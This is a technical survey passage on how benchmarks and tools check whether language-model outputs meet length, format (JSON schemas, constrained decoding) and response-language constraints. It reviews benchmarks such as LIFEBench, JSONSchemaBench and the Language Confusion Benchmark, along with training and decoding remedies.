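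The 140-word summary from the running example has LD = 0.4. It scores 100 × e^(−0.8), or 44.9, whether the instruction was "exactly 100" or "at most 100". A 60-word summary has LD = −0.4, which scores 13.5 for "exactly 100" but 100 for "at most 100". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalise short outputs more heavily because users can delete extra text more easily than they can write missing text.

| Words, with a limit of 100 | Pass/fail | MaXIFE, out of 100 | LIFEBench |
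|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | pass | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | fail | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| 120 | fail | 20 | 67.0 |
| 140 | fail | 0 | 44.9 |
| 300 | fail | 0 | 1.8 |

(There is a discrepancy in the LIFEBench paper. It gives 22.3 as the score for an output 50% too long, which corresponds to a constant of 3 in the second line. The stated constant of 2 gives 36.8.)

LIFEBench's mean deviation and mean Length Score can seem to contradict each other because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues score each output separately and then average the scores. Suri-I-ORPO, a model trained to write long texts, had a mean deviation of 1838% when the instruction was "at most 16 words", yet its mean Length Score was 53.6. Putting the mean deviation into the Length Score formula would give a score of practically zero.

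Suppose, as a simplified case, that 53.6% of the outputs stay within 16 words, so each has a deviation of zero and a score of 100. The others are so long that they score almost nothing. The average score is then about 53.6, however long the others are. For the average deviation to reach 1838%, the others must average roughly 650 words, a deviation of about 3960%. A reader needs the average score to infer that about half the outputs were acceptable, and the average deviation to see that the rest were far too long.

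### What LIFEBench found

LIFEBench starts from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. There are 120 open-ended questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Each task is combined with three kinds of length limit (exactly, at most and at least) and ten target lengths, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The target lengths double from 16 to 8,192 words or Chinese characters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 26 models available in early 2025 on these prompts.

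Exact lengths were the hardest. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score on these, 75.4, and only two other models reached 60. Nineteen models scored above 90 for "at most" limits, and six did for "at least" limits. Within these averages, scores varied widely by target length, as the results for two OpenAI models show.

| Length Score by target | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
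| GPT-4o, exactly | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, at most | 98.4 | 89.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, at least | 99.7 | 100 | 90.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, exactly | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| o3-mini, at most | 99.2 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, at least | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 76.2 |

GPT-4o's perfect scores for "at most" at the longest targets are weak evidence of length control, because a model that writes 800 words whatever the limit would also score 100 there. Similarly, almost any full answer would meet a minimum of 16 words. Only short upper limits and long lower limits really test length control, so an average over all ten targets includes many easy cases.

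Of the 26 models, 19 scored lowest on summaries. The documents they had to summarize were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, and input length seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers gave models shorter and longer versions of the same text to continue, 21 models followed the length instruction less well as the input grew. Nearly all models also did worse in Chinese, where they tended to write too much.

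### Why models miss the target

One likely cause is that models do not reliably count the words they have written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked each model to add a word count to its output. In the examples they highlight, models wrote too much for short targets and gave a count that was too low, but wrote too little for long targets and gave a count that was too high. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length.

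Yuan found the same problem in unrequested claims about length. Of 233 answers, 29 included a count or a claim that the answer met the required length. Twelve of these claims were true, 16 were false and one could not be checked. One answer included a claim that it exceeded the required 501 characters, but it contained 438.

A model's internal state may nevertheless contain usable information about length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression to predict response length from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token, the activations predicted length well from the second layer onwards. At the first token, before the rest of the response was written, they predicted it to some extent from about the tenth layer. This shows that the activations correlate with length, but not that the model uses this information to determine whether to stop.

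Training the models only to count barely changed their LIFEBench scores, which went from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. So better counting alone did not make the models write to the requested length.

When the target is very long, models also sometimes miss it because they stop early or refuse the task. At 8,192 words, this affected more than 10% of outputs on average. The researchers also asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if a model's advertised maximum was lower. Only seven of the 26 models consistently reached the target even in their longest 10% of outputs. Most of those that fell short stopped well before their token limit, so the limit was not the cause.

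Inability to write long texts doesn't fully explain why o3-mini missed an exact length target. When asked for "exactly 8,192 words", it deviated from the target by 66% on average. When asked for "at least 8,192 words", it fell short by 12% on average, so it could write much longer texts than it usually did for the exact target.

### Training, reasoning and counting tools

LARFT trains a model on two tasks together: writing to a target length and counting the words in its own responses. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a program gives each a reward of max(0, 1 − |n − N| / N), where n is the word count and N the target. A 120-word response to a 100-word target earns 0.8. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The program then turns the same responses, including those that missed the target, into counting exercises by adding a question about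 how many words they contain. It has already counted the words, so nobody has to label the data. The weight on counting declines as training proceeds.

On LIFEBench targets under 4,000 words, LARFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.8 to 80.6 and cut its average deviation from 31% to 11%. Training with the length reward alone reached 70.9. Teaching models to count first and then training them on the reward beat reward-only training by an average of 3.9 points across four models, but did not match LARFT. Learning to count therefore seems to help when a model is also rewarded for meeting the target length.

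The gains came with some losses in other skills. Zhang, Du and colleagues call the average decline of 1.45 points on general benchmarks marginal. But Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.5 to 74.5, and its IFEval score fell from 85.9 to 81.4.

Reasoning before answering has a less consistent effect. The three best models on exact targets in LIFEBench all reason. In its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a draft, counts the words and revises, which works for some short targets but breaks down for long ones. Comparing related models with and without reasoning gives mixed results. Reasoning raised the exact-length score from 55.4 to 61.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 52.1 to 57.7 for Qwen3-235B, but it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B and lowered the score from 48.4 to 44.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

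Tracking length outside the model has produced larger gains. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate, after every token, how much text remained. The estimate guides the choice of the next token without changing the model that writes the text. In a version of LIFEBench that measures length in tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's exact-length score from 30.9 to 64.8 in one pass. An existing method that revises the text over eight rounds scored 71.3 alone and 83.6 with the estimator.

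Yuan's system uses an ordinary counting program instead. It can control when generation ends, and if the answer still fails, it sends the model the broken constraint and the target. It was tested on 72 prompts that requested a length and on which the models had failed at least one constraint. The original answers met the requested length on 12 of these prompts, and the system's answers did so on 40 to 60, depending on how it made repairs. In a separate test, telling a model to try again and meet all the requirements had little effect, so the improvement came from specific feedback, control during generation, or both.

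Correcting the length can make the text worse. In a blind comparison of 60 answers, an AI annotator judged 57 of the originals usable, but only 36 after the system asked for full rewrites. Changing only the part that failed left 45 usable.

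## How is format checked, and can violations be made impossible?

Programs check format at three levels. A *pattern check* looks for particular characters in the text, such as an asterisk at the start of a line. A *parse check* tests whether the whole output follows the rules of a format such as JSON. *Schema validation* compares the parsed data with a *schema*, which lists the required fields, the type of each field and sometimes the permitted values. Developers can also restrict what the model is able to write, which prevents most violations.

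### One output at three levels

Suppose the user wants a French summary of the TechCorp article as a JSON object with two extra fields. One gives the revenue as a number, and the other compares it with forecasts, as "above", "below" or "in line". A correct output might be:

```
{"summary": "TechCorp a réalisé un chiffre d'affaires de 2,1 milliards de dollars, moins que prévu.",
 "revenue_billion_usd": 2.1,
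 "versus_forecast": "below"}
```

A very simple pattern check would test whether the output starts with `{` and ends with `}`. Small changes to the output make it fail at different levels of checking.

| Change to the output | Pattern | Parser | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| "Voici le résumé :" before the first brace | fail | fail | fail |
| Revenue written the French way, as 2,1 | pass | fail | fail |
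| Revenue written as "2.1", in quotation marks | pass | pass | fail |
| "below" changed to "above" | pass | pass | pass |

The French decimal comma breaks the JSON because a comma after a value ends the field, so the parser expects the name of another field and finds a 1. Putting the number in quotation marks is legal JSON, but it turns the number into a string, and the schema requires a number. The last change makes the output false but doesn't change the result of any check, a problem that a later section covers.

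### Bullets, fences and opening remarks

Programs usually check bullets, titles and section headings only by matching a pattern, which recognises only the notation the programmer anticipated. IFEval's prompts therefore tend to specify the notation. If a prompt asks only for three bullet points, the model may use asterisks, hyphens, round "•" characters or numbers. A pattern that accepts only asterisks would miss the other three, though any reader would accept them. A careless pattern can also count too many bullets, because a Markdown line that opens with bold text also starts with an asterisk. Even Zhou and colleagues use two notations for titles in their paper, with double square brackets in the introduction and double angle brackets in the list of instruction types.

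JSON output often fails to parse because of a *code fence*, a line of three backticks before and after the text that makes it display as a block of code. Loose scoring would pass otherwise valid JSON in a fence, since its edits include deleting the first and last lines. It would not pass an output with an opening remark above the fence, because two lines would have to be deleted from the top. A checker can strip fences and remarks before parsing, but it should not if other software will parse the raw output, because the fence would cause a real failure there.

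*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by telling models not to use fences and to put the output between fixed start and end markers. However, the small model Phi-3-mini often mistyped the end marker when converting TOML (a configuration file format) to YAML (another data format), and lost points for it.

StructEval's scoring of text formats falls between parsing and schema validation. It gives 20% of the score for output that parses and 80% for the presence of expected fields, identified by paths such as `authors[1].affiliation`, the affiliation of the second author. One sample prompt asks for metadata about an invented article, with exactly two authors and a list of keywords. Its published paths include `keywords[2]`, the third keyword, so an output with two keywords would lose points even though the prompt sets no minimum. No path tests for a third author, which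 a schema could forbid.

### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* prevents format errors during generation. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Software compiles the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output.
2. Before each new token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to find which tokens could come next in a valid output.
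3. It *masks* all other tokens by setting their probability to zero.
4. It samples one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.

In symbols, if s is the text so far, p(t | s) is the probability the model gives to token t, and v(t, s) is 1 if the grammar permits t after s and 0 otherwise, the new probability is

p′(t | s) = p(t | s) × v(t, s) / Σᵤ p(u | s) × v(u, s)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose the model has reached the value of `versus_forecast` and, because it is writing in French, gives a probability of 60% to "inférieur", 24% to "below", 12% to "above" and 4% to "in line". (The figures are invented, and each value counts as one token.) The mask removes "inférieur", and the other three rise to 60%, 30% and 10%.

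The software has to recompute the mask at every step because the valid tokens depend on the text so far. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid at the start of an object with a field called "value", but not once the model has written `{"val`. To compute the mask, some tools compile the schema into a finite-state machine, which cannot track unlimited nesting because it has a fixed number of states. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can represent objects nested inside objects of the same kind to any depth.

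Masking can also make a value wrong. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model about to write "89,000" where the grammar permits only digits. With the comma blocked, the model might write an extra zero instead and produce 890000. In the TechCorp output, a model that started to write 2,1 could end up with a revenue of 2, because the grammar allows the comma to end the field and then blocks the 1.

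The delay that constrained decoding adds depends on the tool. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 4.9 seconds on average. Constrained decoding can also save time, because the software can fill in text that the schema fully determines, such as field names. On one set of schemas, Geng and colleagues found that the tool Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

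### Exceptions to the guarantee

When OpenAI introduced the feature, a new GPT-4o model scored 93% on the company's test of complex schemas with training alone, and 100% with constrained decoding added. However, the guarantee applies only to outputs that the model finishes. Text cut off at the token limit may lack its closing brace. A model may also refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal might not match the schema. OpenAI and Anthropic flag these cases in the response, so a developer can detect them without parsing the text.

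OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, distinguishes schema enforcement from the older "JSON mode", which ensures only that the output parses. In JSON mode, the TechCorp output could leave out the revenue field. With JSON mode, developers must also ask for JSON in the prompt, because otherwise the model may produce whitespace, which is legal in JSON, until it runs out of tokens.

Providers support only part of the JSON Schema language. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, its service rejects schemas that set a minimum or maximum for a number, limit the length of a string or refer to themselves. OpenAI accepts numeric limits, except for fine-tuned models. JSON Schema has no keyword for word count. A developer might try to write "at most 100 words" as a pattern with up to 100 repetitions, but Anthropic does not support complex patterns with large ranges. So a schema can readily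 guarantee only one of the three constraints in the running example, the JSON format.

A finished output can still break a supported schema because Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of permitted values. A field limited to "Conversation topic 3" may contain "Conversation Topic 3", which a strict validator would reject even though the response carries no error message. Developers who use constrained decoding therefore still have a reason to run the checker afterwards.

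### What the benchmarks found

JSONSchemaBench tests constrained decoding systems more than it tests models. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six systems. *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that a system accepts without an error. *Empirical coverage* is the share for which the output then passes validation, and the *compliance rate* is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. The hardest GitHub set they tested has schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

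| System, hard GitHub schemas | Declared | Empirical | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service accepted few of these schemas, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. It ran on OpenAI's own model, while the others ran on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so the coverage figures are not directly comparable. Outlines scored low mainly because it exceeded the time limits of 40 seconds for compiling and 40 seconds for generation.

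Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, where each case comes with valid and invalid examples. A tool is *over-constrained* if it blocks a valid example and *under-constrained* if it lets an invalid one through. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 of the 45 categories, but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance failed to compile in 25 and was under-constrained in one. A compile error at least tells the developer that there is no guarantee, whereas an under-constrained tool can return invalid output without warning. (Guidance did best overall, and the benchmark's code is hosted under the Guidance project's account.)

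StructEval tests 12 models on 2,035 examples in 18 formats. GPT-4o had the highest average score, at 76.0. Most models scored above 90 when writing JSON, HTML or CSV from a description. Less common formats were much harder. Open models averaged 8.6% when writing TOML, and all models did poorly with Mermaid, a language for diagrams.

Two 2026 benchmarks score content separately from structure. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all converted to text first. GPT-5.4's output parsed and matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answers exactly. Exact matching is strict, since "United States" scores zero where the reference is "American", and so do correct list items in the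 wrong order. The researchers work for a company that entered its own model, which came sixth. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also reports the validity of the JSON separately from the accuracy of the extracted data. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of that benchmark, the way the prompt was written mattered more than the size of the model.

Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, with and without constrained decoding. Without it, eight of the 70 outputs were invalid, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 78.6% to 100% across models. Some of the errors were prices written as strings, like the revenue in the TechCorp example. With either of two constrained decoding tools, every output was valid, though the sample was small, with only 14 outputs per model in each condition.

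### Does a required format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that requiring a format can lower a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks. They gave five models reasoning and classification tasks and compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Nearly all its JSON parsed, so broken syntax does not explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse, so its drop is weaker evidence that the format harmed reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it limits the possible answers.

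Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task that asks for the last letters of several words, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the model could not use the reasoning to reach the answer. A schema can prevent this by putting the reasoning first. However, Anthropic's service moves required fields ahead of optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would still come after a required answer.

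In a 2024 rebuttal that Geng and colleagues cite, Will Kurt blamed the decline on poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues reran the three reasoning tasks with his prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy with constrained decoding was the same or higher in every case, and Guidance raised it by about 3 points on each task (from 80.1% to 83.8% on GSM8K). But the task format was always a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field, so the test can't show whether asking for JSON itself does harm. It is evidence that masking does little harm to a model already prompted to write JSON.

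In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, and compared free text with four formats. For the six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without constrained decoding. Constrained decoding did raise the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

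Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and some did better on the logic puzzles. However, GPT-5.4-nano lost accuracy once masking was added for formats other than JSON. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points in XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of working out the problem.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) disputes the claim that format requirements don't hurt newer closed models. Fan gave models 100 hard mathematics problems and asked for free reasoning, for JSON with a long list of fields, or for the same information in ordinary prose. The prose version shows how much of any loss comes from the longer instructions.

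| Accuracy | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points with JSON in Fan's tests, but its mathematics score rose slightly with JSON in Lee and colleagues' tests. The schemas probably explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues used one field for reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan's prompt also required the model to describe the problem, the known values and the approach, and to verify each step. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished, which Fan says caused most of its loss. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the token limit and no truncated answers, so length cannot be the whole cause. With OpenAI's plain JSON mode and no long list of fields, it lost only 9 points, which was not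 statistically significant.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on competition problems, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. The net difference was seven problems out of 133, too few to settle whether the strongest models lose accuracy. On easy problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points for every model Fan tested. Overall, the evidence suggests that a short schema has little effect on a capable model's accuracy, and that the risk of losing accuracy grows when the task is hard for the model or the schema requires a lot of extra writing.

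Letting the model solve the problem before it formats the answer recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second call. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Letting the model reason before its visible answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11, and it did not help with writing. Fan had models do both steps in one response, which recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B.

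## How is the language of an answer checked?

The remaining constraint in the running example is that the summary must be in French. A word counter and a JSON parser apply fixed rules, but no short rule separates French from every other language. Language identifiers instead learn the difference from examples and return the most probable language, so their result is an estimate.

### How a language identifier works

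Fast identifiers usually rely on *character n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive characters. The three-character n-grams in "les prix" include "les", "pri" and "rix". In training, a program counts how often each n-gram occurs in texts labeled by language. The counts might show that "eau" is common in French and "ght" in English.

To classify a new text, the program combines the evidence from many n-grams. The Python library langdetect does this with naive Bayes, a method that multiplies probabilities:

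P(L | g₁, …, gₖ) ∝ P(L) × P(g₁ | L) × … × P(gₖ | L)

Here L is a language, g₁ to gₖ are n-grams from the text, and P(g | L) is how often g occurs in L. The program scales the results to add up to 1 across all languages, then returns the language with the highest probability. That probability is the *confidence score*. Another common identifier, fastText, learns a list of numbers for each word and n-gram. It averages the lists over the text and gives the average to a linear classifier, which also produces a probability for each language.

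Under this formula, a longer text gives stronger evidence of its language. Suppose French and Italian start out equally likely, and each n-gram in a text is 1.5 times as common in French. Five n-grams favour French by about 8 to 1, while 50 favour it by hundreds of millions to 1. The formula treats n-grams as independent, although neighbouring ones overlap, so it tends to overstate the evidence. A confidence score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the identifier is right 99% of the time.

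### Texts that identifiers get wrong

Language identifiers can mislabel very short texts. The bug report *Automatic language detection misidentifies language in some cases* lists examples from Wikimedia's identifier, which classified "Moon" as Wolof, "Translate this page" as Kinyarwanda and "Jazz is a music genre" as Sardinian. Lingua is a library that aims to do better on short texts. According to its documentation, *lingua-language-detector-2.2.0 metadata and description*, most of its competitors need "quite lengthy text fragments".

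Extra length helps less with closely related languages. Indonesian and Malay share so much vocabulary that even a full paragraph may contain few n-grams that distinguish them. Language identifiers can also misclassify romanised text. An identifier trained on Hindi only in the Devanagari script has no useful statistics for Hindi typed in the Latin alphabet, and will probably choose a language normally written in that alphabet.

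Many acceptable answers also contain more than one language. A French programming tutorial includes code with English keywords, and a French article may quote an English speaker or list American company names. The TechCorp summary mixes languages too, because its JSON field names are English and the schema requires the English value "below". As with word counts, the checker should test only the summary field.

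### IFEval's language check

IFEval's language checker uses langdetect. *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds constraints to mathematics problems, includes an adapted copy of Google's code, and the check is only a few lines long:

```
try:
    return detect(output) == required_language
except identification_error:
    return True
```

If langdetect can't identify a language, the output passes. This happens when the text has no letters to analyse, so the answer "42" would pass as French, Hindi or anything else. That seems fair for a number, but a row of punctuation marks would pass too. (Blank answers still fail Google Research's separate test for them.)

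The check is also less strict than the instruction it enforces. *MathIF*'s prompts include the instruction "no other language is allowed", but `detect` returns only the most probable language for the whole text, so a French answer with one English paragraph will usually pass.

A comment in the code refers programmers to the language codes of a different library, langid.py, and gives `zh` as the code for Chinese. The langdetect library uses `zh-cn` and `zh-tw`, so a checker that expects `zh` would fail every Chinese answer. langdetect also samples n-grams at random, so unless the programmer fixes the random seed, a short or ambiguous text can pass on one run and fail on the next. systems-analysis.ru's *IFEval Benchmark* lists the identification library as one reason IFEval scores from different setups may not match.

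### Checking lines and words

A finer check must look at parts of the answer separately. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) built the Language Confusion Benchmark for this purpose in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. They use *language confusion* to mean output in a language the user did not want, whether in the whole response, some lines or single words. They treat it as an error of form, in contrast to hallucination, an error of content. Earlier work on models tuned in English and then used in other languages called the same failure "source language hallucination".

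The benchmark covers 15 languages. Nine use the Latin alphabet (English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese) and six use other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian). In its 2,600 *monolingual* prompts, the user writes in one of these languages and expects a reply in the same language without saying so. In its 4,500 *cross-lingual* prompts, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in one of the other 14, so only these prompts test an explicit constraint.

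The line-level check splits the response at line breaks and runs fastText on each line. It skips lines of four words or fewer because fastText is less accurate on them, so a short English heading in a French report goes unnoticed.

No standard tool identified the language of single words, and language models were not accurate enough at it, so Marchisio and colleagues wrote two heuristics:

- In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese responses, the program looks for lowercase words from an English dictionary. It ignores capitalised entries, which are often names or acronyms.
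- In responses in languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from outside the Unicode range of that alphabet.

The second heuristic would find a Chinese character in a French summary, but not an English word. "TechCorp a publié des results décevants" would probably pass both checks, since most of the line is French and every letter is Latin.

To avoid errors by the tools, the researchers also excluded requests for code, equations, lists and one-word answers, along with questions about Western topics such as US national parks, which invite English names. The benchmark therefore tests language identification on fairly easy text. It also limits responses to 100 tokens, so it cannot detect a switch to English later in a longer answer.

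### Three pass rates

Let R be the set of all responses, E_L those with at least one line in the wrong language, and E_W those with a word-level error. The *line-level pass rate* (LPR) is the share of responses without a line error:

LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

The *word-level pass rate* (WPR) covers only the responses that passed the line check, because a whole line of English would otherwise count as a word error too:

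WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

The *language confusion pass rate* (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value when they are far apart:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose that 20 of 100 responses have a line error, and four of the other 80 have a word error. LPR is 80/100, or 80%. WPR is 76/80, or 95%. LCPR is 2 × 0.80 × 0.95 / 1.75, or 86.9%. The share of responses with neither error is LPR × WPR, or 76%, so reading LCPR as the share of correct responses would overstate it.

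WPR is misleading by itself when most responses fail the line check. For example, the base version of Command R had a cross-lingual WPR of 100% but an LPR of 1.1%, so its WPR was based on about one response in 90. Its LCPR was 2.2%. Command R is a model from Cohere, where Marchisio and colleagues work.

### What the benchmark found in 2024

The table gives line-level pass rates for some of the models. "Complex" is the subset of cross-lingual prompts that people wrote to be demanding, with several tasks in one request.

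| LPR, 2024 | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |

Llama 3 often answered in English whatever the language of the prompt. Its successor almost never did so for monolingual prompts, but every model in the table did worse when explicitly asked to answer in another language. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language instruction was separate from the task, at the start or the end, but only 69% when it was part of a sentence such as "Write an essay in Korean".

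Some of these failures may be errors by the language identifier. GPT-4o scored 94.0% on monolingual Indonesian prompts and at least 97.5% in every other language, and most of the other strong models also had their lowest score in Indonesian. fastText may have misclassified some of the Indonesian as Malay.

### Why models switch languages

Tuning a model on mostly English instructions seems to be one cause of answers in the wrong language. On monolingual prompts in six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the base version of Llama 2 70B had an LPR of 98.5%, while the version tuned to follow instructions had 6.0%. Marchisio and colleagues tested this explanation on Command R's base version. Tuning it on English examples lowered its monolingual LPR from 86.2% to 77.8%, but tuning it on a mixture with 10% of examples in other languages raised it to 98.3%. The mixture made almost no difference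 on cross-lingual prompts (78.2% against 78.3%), perhaps because their instructions are in English anyway.

Random sampling also affects how often a model switches language. Models usually draw each token at random from a *nucleus*, the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. In 15 Chinese responses from Command R, the researchers found nine *confusion points*, where the model switched into English. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at these points and 1.61 elsewhere, so switches tended to happen where the model had several plausible continuations. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, lowered Command R's monolingual WPR from 97.2% to 86.5%.

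Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested how much depends on those single tokens. Whenever Llama 3 8B switched languages, they replaced the first wrong token with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model would have written, then let Llama 3 continue. Average monolingual LPR rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version itself scored 96.8%, so much of the confusion remained after the correction.

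Nie and colleagues then looked at which tokens each layer of the model favoured just before a switch. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, even when the answer was correctly in another language. In correct answers, target-language tokens overtook them in the last few layers, but this did not happen at confusion points. One weakness in this evidence is that they used fastText to label single tokens, which are far shorter than the text Marchisio and colleagues trusted it to label. For Arabic and Chinese, the script identifies the language in most cases, but the labels for Portuguese and Turkish must be noisy.

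### Remedies

Multilingual tuning works well against language confusion but requires training. Nie and colleagues instead edited about 100 neurons in Llama 3 8B. They chose neurons that mattered at confusion points, where the output switches to the wrong language, in the original model but not in its multilingual version. For most languages, the edit reduced confusion as much as multilingual tuning did, without harming general ability.

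Giving examples in the prompt can raise or lower LPR. Five worked examples raised the cross-lingual LPR of Command R's base version from 1.1% to 95.0%. For the tuned Command R, a single example improved cross-lingual LPR from 68.1% to 82.9% but cut monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3%.

A third approach changes token probabilities during generation, as constrained decoding does for JSON, but forbids no tokens. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) adds a constant α to the model's raw score for every token in the target language's script. This multiplies the odds of those tokens against all others by e^α and leaves their odds against each other unchanged. If the model gives 30% to a Korean token and 70% to an English one, boosting Korean with α = 2 raises the Korean token to 76%. An adaptive version adds α only when the most probable tokens inside and outside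 the script have similar probabilities, so the model can still write an English product name when that name is clearly more probable.

They tested both versions on news summaries that Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote in eight languages. The figures below are the average share of lines in the wrong language.

| Wrong-language lines | Language not stated | Language stated | Boosting | Adaptive boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
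| Russian | 93.8% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Korean | 99.6% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Arabic | 99.3% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| French | 47.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from stating the language in the prompt, and boosting removes much of the remaining error. Summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Plain boosting did not measurably slow generation, but the adaptive version generated 838 tokens per second, compared with 1,146 for the unmodified model.

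A check based on scripts cannot reliably tell French from English, because both use the Latin script. When the prompt did not state the language, 47.1% of French lines were in the wrong language, but a token-level Unicode check found errors in only 0.24% of tokens. Boosting has the same limitation, and Ukarapol and colleagues say it is less effective for languages that overlap with the Latin script.

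### A graded measure

The pass rates treat one stray English line and a response in five languages as the same failure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, propose *language confusion entropy*, which depends on how the output is distributed across languages. They identify the language of each line or word with Lingua, and use fastText for languages that Lingua doesn't cover. If p(x) is the share of language x, X₁ the set of expected languages and X₂ the set of unexpected ones, then

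H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the first sum runs over X₁ and the second over X₂. An output entirely in the one expected language scores 0. With natural logarithms and French as the only expected language, some mixed outputs would score as follows:

| Share of lines | Line check | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% French, 5% English | fail | 0.15 |
| 80% French, 20% English | fail | 0.37 |
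| 80% French, 10% English, 10% Spanish | fail | 0.51 |
| 10% French, 90% English | fail | 2.17 |

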